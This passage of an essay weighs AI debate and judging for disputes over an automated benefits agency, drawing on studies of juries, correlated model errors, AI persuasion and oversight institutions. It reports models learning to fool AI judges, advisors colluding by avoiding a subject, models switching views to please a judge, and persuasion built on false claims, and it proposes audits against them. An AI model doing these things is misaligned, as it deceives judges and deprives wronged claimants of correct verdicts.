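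A jury's accuracy also depends on which cases reach it. *The Judging Game*, an article on judicial decisions, argues that parties tend to settle clear cases out of court, leaving cases so finely balanced that the rulings of competent, mostly impartial judges can look like coin tosses. If rival advisors led the agency to concede its obvious mistakes early, juries would hear only the difficult cases, and their accuracy could fall even though more claimants were getting the right result.

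### Who should decide?

No study has compared a single citizen, a jury, a professional court and AI judges on the same disputes about an automated institution. The accuracy column below therefore combines results from very different settings. The last column is a judgement about why the public might favour each one.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One citizen | 58 to 88 per cent right in debates between AI advisors | Low | Weak, since the result depends on who happens to be chosen |
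| Random jury | Slightly better, unless most people share the mistake | Rises with each juror | Strong, since anyone might serve, but juries seldom give reasons |
| Professional court | Unknown for software, but it can order disclosure | Highest per case | Strong, since it publishes reasons and others can appeal |
| AI judges | Sometimes above citizens, but copies err together | Lowest | Weak, since no member of the public decides |

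In the COVID-19 experiment, a debate took one judge about eleven minutes. At that pace, 1,000 disputes would take 183 hours of citizens' time with one judge each, 550 hours with three and 2,200 hours with twelve. Real disputes would take longer, and an agency making millions of decisions would have many more than 1,000. Three jurors take up three times as much time as one and may be right only four percentage points more often, so a court would do better to save juries for cases in which a first judge is unsure or a mistake would be serious.

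The professional court's main advantage is its power to get evidence, such as the error log in the Horizon case. But most people whose benefit payments are reduced will never get a High Court trial.

AI judges are attractive because they are cheap. Volokh (2019), a law professor, argues that if software can regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and is secure against hacking, society should accept it as a judge. This test rewards persuasive writing, but a judge in a debate needs to resist persuasion. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, thinks much of the public may not tolerate cheaper judges who are noticeably less accurate. Nobody would have to trade accuracy for cost if AI judges proved more accurate than human ones, but Hasday asks how anyone could show that they were. Agreement with human judges wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that it isn't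 enough for juries.

Adding more AI judges helps less than adding people with different views, because AI judges tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among juries of one family of models, Qwen3, on a standard test. At a correlation of 0.95, a jury of any size is worth barely more than one independent judge. Juries of MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7, which limits their worth to about one and a half independent judges. Mixing models helps somewhat. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine was worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was right 89.61 per cent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model, at three times the cost.

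Advisors can also practise on AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind) reports that a model trained against an AI judge learns to fool it, and that adding an opponent reduces the problem. An agency with a copy of the court's AI judge could test thousands of versions of its argument in private and use the winning one against every claimant. It could also rehearse before people, but it would not know who would sit on the next jury.

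## What if the advisors are unequal, or wrong in the same way?

An agency that makes millions of payments can spend far more on its advisor than a claimant can. Some of the best evidence on how much this difference might matter comes from murder cases in Philadelphia.

### A stronger advocate on one side

It is usually hard to tell how much a lawyer affects a case, because wealthy clients choose the best lawyers and lawyers choose which cases to take. From April 1993, Philadelphia instead used a rotation for murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer. Every fifth defendant went to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants in cases from 1994 to 2005, with estimates that allow for some defendants later changing lawyers.

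A public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent, from about 26 in 100 to about 10. Expected time in prison fell by 24 per cent, from 11 years to a little over 8. Anderson and Heaton also report 19 per cent fewer murder convictions, but that result is less secure because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the defendants, and it loses significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. About 80 per cent of defendants in both groups were convicted of at least one charge.

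The study shows that the result of a very serious case can depend heavily on who argues it. It doesn't show that better speakers sway judges and juries. Clients of public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, probably to lesser charges in many cases, so some of the benefit came from knowing when not to go to trial. The study also doesn't show which sentences were right.

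In AI debates, defending the truth is an advantage, but a stronger opponent can cancel it. Khan and colleagues rated AI debaters on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive.

On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins 76 per cent of the time. Suppose arguing for the truth adds 200 points to an advisor's rating, and the agency buys an advisor rated 200 points above the claimant's. When a cut is lawful, the agency's advisor has a 400-point lead and wins 91 per cent of the time. When it is unlawful, the advisors are level and each wins half the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 cuts.

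| | Equal advisors | Stronger advisor for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful cuts upheld, out of 900 | 684 | 818 |
| Unlawful cuts recognised, out of 100 | 76 | 50 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 760 | 868 |

The agency could truthfully say that its expensive new advisor had made verdicts more accurate, even though people the agency had wronged now had no better than an even chance of a correct verdict.

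Gaps of roughly this size exist between real models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four leading models debate one another before an AI judge. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70 per cent of its debates. The debates were about moral questions, so neither side had the advantage of defending the true answer.

### Paying for the weaker side

*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains) models the effect of wealth. It finds that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas opposing parties can spend only what they have.

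Public money for the claimant's advisor would relax that limit, but Philadelphia shows that it may not be enough. The county paid the private lawyers too. They received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Lawyers in federal death penalty trials worked an average of 1,889 hours per case. Two Philadelphia lawyers who worked that many hours would have earned just over $2 an hour. The private lawyers also had to ask a judge for money to hire experts. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators and had their own budget for experts.

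A government that paid a flat price per debate would create the same problem, because the supplier would make more money if its advisor searched only a few files. The government would have to pay for the search as well as the argument.

Giving both sides the same model would equalise their basic skill. But the agency could still give its copy more computing time, better instructions and, as in the example of the selected batches of files, more evidence to choose from. Any rule requiring equal advisors would have to cover these advantages too.

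A better advisor for the claimant would not prevent every mistake. Michael and colleagues found that in 38 per cent of the story debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater.

### Persuasion without truth

Even if the advisors are equally skilled, the wrong one may win by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 online conversations. In most of the experiments, participants discussed a British policy for about 14 minutes without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far their agreement moved towards the persuader's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

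| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| International competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies and researched them in advance. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

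The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had already linked making more claims to greater persuasion, in experiments that randomly varied the AI's instructions.

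Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that decline would not help a claimant whose judge rules the same afternoon.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), finds the result reassuring. He argues that if persuasion requires facts, reality limits what people can be persuaded of. But this limit is weak if listeners can't tell facts from made-up claims, and these participants mostly couldn't.

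They also had nobody to point out the made-up claims, because each conversation had a single persuader, as in a consultancy. The results therefore give more reason to worry about the agency's own chatbot than about debate.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. The model won 51.2 per cent of the debates. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and convincingness. Having an opponent may have kept the model's fluency from deciding the result, but the model was also much weaker than those in the conversation experiments, so comparing the two studies can't show how much an opponent helps.

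The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues better isolates the effect of rhetoric. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI systems about who had committed a crime. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early point meant to anchor the judge's view. The speeches still used only facts from the story. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Debate's usual advantage over consultancy is only slightly larger, at about ten points.

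Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the trick. But an advisor trained to win might discover better tricks than these four.

A court could reduce the advantage of making many claims by limiting how many an advisor may make in one turn and requiring each factual claim to link to a record. It should limit each turn rather than the whole debate, because a short debate favours the side with less to prove. If the limit is three claims per turn, for example, the opponent can answer those three before the advisor makes more.

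### Does conviction favour the truth?

Advisors might also argue better when they believe what they are saying. To test this, Carro, Mester and colleagues first recorded which side four models took on a set of moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They asked each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides, and all four were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally taken.

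This would help the true side only as far as the models' beliefs are true. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of disputed claims, and a copy arguing for what the model believes beats a copy arguing against it 60 per cent of the time. The true side then wins only 58 per cent of debates, because conviction helps the false side whenever the model is mistaken. A judge who had nothing but conviction to go on would do much better to ask the model what it believed, since the answer would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

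Conviction may not have caused the difference. The judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and when both sides spoke at the same time, it favoured the same answer to a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whoever was arguing. If its opinions resembled the debaters', a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. When a different model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and these arguments also tended to cite more evidence. A judge who rewarded these qualities might therefore favour a debater arguing against its own beliefs.

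Khan and colleagues' results are better evidence that truth helps a debater, because their questions had right answers. But the debater with the right answer could also find many supporting quotations in the text, so its advantage may not have come from believing the answer. And an agency could change what its advisor believes by training it on the agency's own manuals.

### When both advisors miss the same thing

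Advisors with assigned sides always disagree about the verdict, but they can still share a mistake. Suppose both have wrongly learned that the statute lets the agency count a lodger's wages. The claimant's advisor would have no reason to object to counting them and might argue about rounding errors instead, so the judge would not hear that the agency had misapplied the statute.

AI models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so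 did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee two independent opinions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Legal questions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a right answer is useful only if somebody can recognise it. With four options per question, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would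 be right just as often.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast 568 events. These models are now old. The figure also probably overstates how much they had in common, because two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure without sharing any misconception.

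Multiple-choice tests have a related problem. Some wrong answers tempt everybody, so two models can make the same mistake without being especially similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by asking each model every question five times, counting how often two models give the same wrong answer, and comparing the result with how often other models agree on a wrong answer to that question. A public body could use a test like this to choose advisors whose mistakes differ.

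Without such a test, a judge should be careful about claims that both advisors accept. Suppose each advisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is correct 98.8 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, this falls to 92.3 per cent, only slightly better than the 90 per cent for one advisor alone. People in the maths experiment did well to trust experts who agreed, but the researchers had shown both experts the correct answer.

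Using one model for both sides therefore makes the advisors more equal but also more likely to share a mistake. A court could avoid this tradeoff by giving both sides the same several models. The claimant's advisor could then raise a point that only one of the models found, such as the statute's exclusion of lodgers' wages, and the judge could look it up.

### Could the advisors collude?

In a single debate, one advisor's win is the other's loss, so both could gain from fixing the result only through something outside the score. For instance, a company that supplied both advisors and the agency's payment program would lose business if debates kept exposing faults in the program. The two advisors could protect the company without communicating if both avoided the same subject. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue,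 even if everyone has equal access to the models.

Advisors could also stop opposing each other without anyone intending it. In the technology debates, Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful might end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. A claimant would need similar protection against an advisor that conceded too readily.

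Private lawyers appointed to represent defendants in Philadelphia are a human parallel. Judges with crowded schedules appointed them, and the court paid their fees from its own budget. Some of Anderson and Heaton's interviewees thought that lawyers who wanted more appointments avoided asking for experts or using time-consuming strategies. At least one appointed lawyer denied it. If those interviewees were right, lawyers held back in defending their clients even though nobody had made a deal with the prosecution.

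An auditor could test for this by mixing cuts already known to be unlawful into the caseload of the claimants' advisor and counting how many it contested. If the advisor contested 90 per cent of the unlawful cuts made by other companies' software but only 60 per cent of those made by its own supplier's software, the auditor would have good reason to replace the advisor. The supplier must not know which cases are tests.

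### Who picks the advisors and the question?

The agency should not choose the claimants' advisor. Experience in Philadelphia suggests that the court shouldn't either, since a judge with many cases may prefer an advisor that raises few objections. The American Bar Association recommends that public defence lawyers be selected, funded and paid independently of judges. By the same reasoning, a separate public body could choose the claimants' advisor, much as a public defender's office hires its own staff.

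That body would still depend on the government for money, and ministers might cut its budget if claimants won too often. A law could prevent this by requiring the government to give the body a pound for the claimants' advisor for every pound the agency spends on its own. Somebody else should do the auditing, because the body would have little reason to look for faults in an advisor it had chosen.

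Who chooses the question may matter as much as who controls the advisors. The agency might ask whether the program applied its rules correctly to the claimant's file. If the rules treat a person with a blank field as a family member, the answer is yes, even though the cut was unlawful. The claimant would ask whether the cut was lawful, and a legislator might ask how many other people had lost money in the same way.

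Letting the advisors choose their own questions would be risky. When Carro, Mester and colleagues described the judge's outlook to their models and let them choose a side, the models often abandoned their own view for one the judge would like. An advisor might likewise choose a question because its answer would be welcome.

The claimant should therefore be able to frame the question in her own case. The agency should be able to object to the question but not rewrite it. The independent body could ask broader questions about the program when several complaints pointed to the same fault. The agency should not be able to end those debates by quietly repaying one claimant.

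## Would a correct verdict leave the public understanding more?

Suppose the judge in the benefits case correctly rules that the cut was unlawful, and the claimant gets her money back. The judge may still be unable to explain what the program does, and the public may have learned nothing.

A judge can reach the right answer without learning how the program works. In the maths experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins, students did well by choosing whatever answer both experts gave, which took no maths. Longer exposure doesn't guarantee understanding either. *When Does Deliberating Improve Decisionmaking?* (McCubbins and Rodriguez, 2006) cites an American Bar Association committee that interviewed jurors after a six-week trial over trade secrets and found that some could recall nothing about the opening statements or the antitrust part of the case.

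One way to test what the judge has learned is to give her new files and ask what the program will do with them. Suppose one file records a lodger as a lodger, a second leaves that field blank for a lodger, and a third leaves it blank for a live-in carer. If the judge remembers only that the claimant won, she has no basis for predicting the results. If she remembers that the program counted a lodger's wages, she will wrongly expect it to count the recorded lodger's wages too. If she remembers that it treats everyone with a blank field as family, she will get all three files right. Her verdict would have been the same whichever of these she remembered. When Carro and colleagues asked people a related question after a debate, their answers were too close to guessing to show that they had learned a general lesson.

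A judge can also learn how the program works while reaching the wrong verdict. The judge might misread the statute and uphold the cut, yet learn exactly what the program does with a blank.

Suppose 5,000 other households have a blank in the same field. A letter telling one woman that her payment is back to $600 doesn't help them. Somebody has to publish the fact about blank fields, and the households have to read and believe it. Anyone can look up what went wrong with Horizon because the judge published his findings at length, not just a ruling for the sub-postmasters.

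### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution that would turn disputes between experts into findings that other people could use. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces what became of the proposal. Governments relied on committees of scientific advisers, but Kantrowitz thought their members often had preconceived ideas and were not accountable to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from its moral and political parts, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges. The judges would be scientists from a neighboring field, so that they could understand the argument without having already taken a side.

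Journalists called it the "science court", and in 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz to work out the details. In the task force's plan, the judges would publish the statements both sides accepted, their findings on the contested ones, and the points they could not settle from the evidence. Elected officials would still decide what to do.

In May 1976 the task force had neither an issue for a trial run nor a timetable, according to Physics Today (1976). That September about 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a test. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and his administration had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and their opponents never agreed to one.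 Kantrowitz later complained that Washington was unwilling to create an institution that might be hard to control.

The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, noticed another obstacle when he and Kantrowitz ran small versions of the procedure. In every case, he recalls in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. He quotes similar advice from a writer on patent disputes, who thought someone with a weak patent should prefer an inexperienced judge to an expert arbitrator who would see its weakness. A benefits agency is winning by default, since its cuts stand unless somebody overturns them, so it would probably join a debate only if the law required it to.

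Critics objected that facts and values do not separate cleanly. Barry Casper argued that even deciding which questions are significant depends on political and value judgements. Others feared that the court's findings would sound more final than the evidence justified and discourage dissent.

Mazur calls the objection about values a red herring. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where chemicals had leaked, people could discuss whether the leak had made residents ill without discussing what the government owed them. This answers only part of Casper's objection. Somebody still has to choose the question, and the agency and the claimant would want different questions.

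Mazur's most useful finding suggests that such a procedure should produce a clear list of the facts in dispute. He refereed between scientists who disagreed about whether the fields around power lines were dangerous, and who had barely been in direct contact during three years of controversy. The two who warned of a hazard wrote down their factual claims, and their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The first pair rewrote the list, and the opponents thought it much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the procedure could isolate the disputed facts.

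In these small trials, experts usually disagreed about less than they had supposed, and nobody had the data to settle the disagreements that remained. Mazur concluded that the court did not need judges. Instead, a referee would help the two sides write a list of what they agreed on and a shorter list of what they did not. The experts in the Horizon case produced similar lists in their joint statements.

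For a household with a blank field, such a list would be more useful than a verdict, because it would show what the program does. But dropping the judge makes less sense in a dispute about an automated agency than in one about power lines, because the data that would settle it are often in the agency's own files, and somebody needs the power to order their release. Mazur's lessons are also one participant's impressions of a handful of university exercises. He thought most of the audience found the exercises educational, but that doesn't measure what they learned.

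### A panel that writes to voters

Researchers have measured learning in Oregon, where citizens can put proposed laws, called ballot measures, to a public vote. The state's Citizens' Initiative Review is the closest working model of a debate meant to inform people who did not attend it. About two dozen voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, spend four or five days on a single measure. They hear advocates for and against it and write a short Citizens' Statement. The secretary of state then puts the statement in the official pamphlet sent to every registered voter (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*).

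Gastil (2023) pooled survey experiments on thirteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018. The 10,872 registered voters were each tested on about six of 82 factual claims. Reading a panel's statement improved their knowledge of the measures, and they showed little sign of accepting only the facts that suited their own side. People with more faith in deliberation improved more, so the statements probably help least those who distrust the process.

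A statement could also change votes without teaching voters anything, if they simply copied the panel. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, considers even this better than copying a party, because the panel has at least studied the measure, but argues that readers also learn enough to choose for themselves. The knowledge scores support this argument. The LSE USAPP blog's *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (2017) reports that reading a 2010 statement on a criminal-justice measure increased opposition to it, but that change alone would not show that readers had learned anything, because they could have been copying the panel.

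These experiments put the statement in front of people, whereas voters in an election have to open the pamphlet. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a set of slides researchers prepared for the Oregon legislature, reports that most voters became aware of the statements and that a large percentage read them. But only 9 per cent of the people approached for the telephone survey responded in 2010, and 4 per cent in 2012. People willing to answer questions about an election are probably more likely than most to have read about it.

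Scholars Strategy Network describes a 2016 survey in which large majorities of readers intended to share the information with other voters, often even when it went against their own preferences, though they may not have followed through. In Massachusetts, which held a pilot that year, focus group members wanted to know more about how the review worked before they would trust its findings.

The 2012 review had a similar evaluation, with a ten-question knowledge test and four experimental groups. According to the summary Democracy Fund published, the review is "not a panacea" for the weaknesses of direct democracy, but ordinary citizens can give their peers accurate and useful information. None of this isolates the effect of the rival advocates, so a panel that had heard only a neutral official might have written an equally good statement.

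The method takes a lot of people's time. If 24 panellists work eight hours a day for four days, one statement takes 768 hours of their time, enough for almost 4,200 eleven-minute debates with one judge each. An agency could not convene a panel for every claimant, but it could convene one on how its program treats blank fields and send the result to all 5,000 households.

### Who bothers to listen?

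Publishing an explanation achieves little if nobody reads it. McCubbins and Rodriguez studied how willing people are to take in information that others offer them. They gave maths problems with two possible answers to college students in groups of four to fifteen. Each student earned $1 for a correct answer, lost $1 for a wrong one, and received another $10 if the whole group was right. Before answering, the students could anonymously recommend an answer and see how many people had recommended each one. In some versions they had to pay to do so.

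| What communication cost | Average earnings per problem |
|---|---|
| No communication allowed | $1.42 |
| Free | $5.53 |
| $2 to recommend an answer | $3.22 |
| $2 to see the recommendations | $1.09 |
| $2 for each | $0.33 |

Boudreau and McCubbins report in a later article that 97 per cent of people chose to receive the information when it was free. A small charge reduced this to 50 per cent and a larger one to 4 per cent. When both sending and seeing recommendations cost money, groups did worse than if they had not communicated, partly because some people paid to send recommendations that hardly anyone paid to see.

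The students' choices look financially sensible, so they don't necessarily show laziness or a lack of curiosity. A student in a group of eight might have no idea of the answer and think the others are guessing too. The chance that the other seven are all right would then be 1 in 128, so she can almost ignore the $10. Seeing a correct recommendation is worth about $1 to her, because it gives her a sure dollar, while guessing earns nothing on average. The experiments charged $1 or $2, so she would roughly break even at the lower price and lose money at the higher one.

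The same reasoning applies to the public. A person whose own payment is safe gains very little from understanding the benefits agency, even if everyone would be better off if the public understood it. Learning about the agency takes an evening's reading rather than $2. Better arguments may not help, because people decide whether to look before they know how good the arguments are. In preliminary results, McCubbins and Rodriguez found that students were no more willing to pay when each recommendation came with a short proof. Boudreau, McCubbins and colleagues later found, in *Making Talk Cheap (and Problems Easy)*, that even a small cost of sending or receiving information made groups much less likely to reach a consensus.

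Oregon reduces the effort required by mailing the statement to voters shortly before they vote. A benefits agency could similarly use the letter announcing a cut to explain the blank field, since someone who has just lost a third of her income has a reason to read the explanation.

### Does the procedure earn trust?

People who skip the details might still believe a conclusion because they know that rival advisors argued over it. Testimony is a comparable case, since witnesses usually swear an oath and face hostile questions. Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, tested whether people find a claim more convincing when told that it came from testimony.

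Across four studies, Nyhan tested whether mentioning testimony changed people's factual beliefs, opinions and predictions. He varied the issue, the speaker and the setting. In a national telephone survey of 514 people, for example, some heard that White House officials had claimed in a press release that private pension accounts would earn a higher return, while others heard that the officials had testified to this before Congress. The fourth study added a picture of a witness taking the oath. The mention of testimony rarely made a clear difference.

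There were exceptions. In a 1998 survey of 1,067 people that Nyhan reanalysed, sworn testimony that the government would keep running air traffic control made people more likely to predict that it would, but testimony about Medicare premiums had almost no effect. In the telephone survey, Republicans became less supportive of limits on medical malpractice lawsuits when the counterargument came from testimony by the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office. This suggested that testimony might be more persuasive when the speaker doesn't take sides. But in a later study of 283 students, in which independent experts spoke under oath, the effects on beliefs and opinions were again indistinguishable from zero.

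Nyhan's participants only heard that testimony had taken place and did not watch a cross-examination, so the experiments don't show that watching one is unconvincing. But most of the public would likewise hear only that a panel had reached a verdict after a debate, without having followed the debate.

It may be good that the label alone persuades few people, because judges in the experiments with AI debaters were often wrong. People who believed every verdict would believe many false things about the agency. The Oregon statement gives readers a conclusion and also facts that they can question.

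### One explainer tied to the record

A public institution could also offer a single AI system, without a debate, that explains official records to anyone who asks. Caputo proposes building administrative law around such tools. The article's central idea is "scrutability", meaning how easily the people who oversee an agency can understand what it does, why, and who is responsible. Caputo cites a recent change to one US air-pollution limit as an example of what goes wrong. The change took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency explained it in a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a concise statement.

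AI could translate material like this into ordinary language and pick out the assumptions a decision depends on. Courts, legislators and citizens could then examine a huge record with little effort. To make sure the record is worth examining, Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" describing each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An agency would also have to go through a new legal process whenever an AI update effectively changed the rule it applies. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

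In the benefits case, these rules might prevent the dispute. If an update had made the program start treating people with blank fields as family members, the agency would have had to justify the change before anyone lost money. If no one had noticed the change, the dossier would still show which version of the program cut the benefits. Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic tools with existing technology, if they are tested in each area of use, but has not tried them with the public.

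An explainer that the agency runs could still leave out the blank field, just as a consultant could. *AI-Voyager*, which researchers at the University of North Carolina presented in November 2026, shows how far good engineering can reduce this problem. When the system explains a law or policy on AI, it ties each factual statement to a passage in one version of the document and removes statements that its own checks find unsupported.

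These checks guard against invention better than against omission. In a test on new questions, where the system first had to find the right documents, its fifteen highest-ranked passages covered 83.0 per cent of the relevant evidence on average. Without the checks, coverage fell to 76.5 per cent, because the checks also make the system search again when they find an unsupported statement. A missing passage might not matter in most answers, but a missing passage about blank fields would matter a great deal to the claimant.

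The 24 people who tried the system were aged 18 to 24, and most used AI often but rarely read policy documents. They explored a New York law on automated hiring by public bodies and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. For each, they read the text alone for three minutes, questioned the AI for nine, and then answered questions aloud with the AI hidden.

Participants mostly took the presence of citations as a reason for trust, even though the researchers had shown them all how to open a citation and each source was one click away. One described citations as a way to cross-check the sources, then added, "I have not checked the sources here." Another said they would choose their questions more carefully if they were really involved in the decision. Even a click may be too much effort when nothing depends on it, which would fit the experiments on paying for information. The researchers recommend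 showing the cited passage beside each claim and asking readers to confirm an important provision before they draft changes.

The system also suggested questions, which influenced what people noticed. One participant followed a suggestion about a 60-day limit on keeping data, realised that the bill did not say what happened afterwards, and later proposed clarifying this. The suggestion helped in this case, but whoever chooses the suggestions has a lot of power. For example, a benefits agency could suggest twenty helpful questions about household income and none about empty fields.

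Participants did ask precise questions about how the rules would work, such as which employees the hiring law covered, how it defined AI and who would enforce it. "What happens if the field is empty?" is the same kind of question, so an explainer might help a claimant find the clue her advisor needs. But the analysis covered how people used the system, not how much they learned, so it cannot show whether they could have predicted how either law would apply to a new case.

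An opposing advisor has a reason to check the sources that readers don't open. The agency could keep one explainer for everyday questions and let the claimants' advisor attach objections to the explainer's answers, each with a link to the record. Readers would see the objections alongside the answers, without having to look for a debate.

No experiment appears to have compared how well people understand a program after receiving a verdict alone, an explainer's answer, the same answer with objections, or a statement by a citizens' panel. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of the four. A week later, they could show everyone ten new files, some with blank fields, and ask what the program would do with each.
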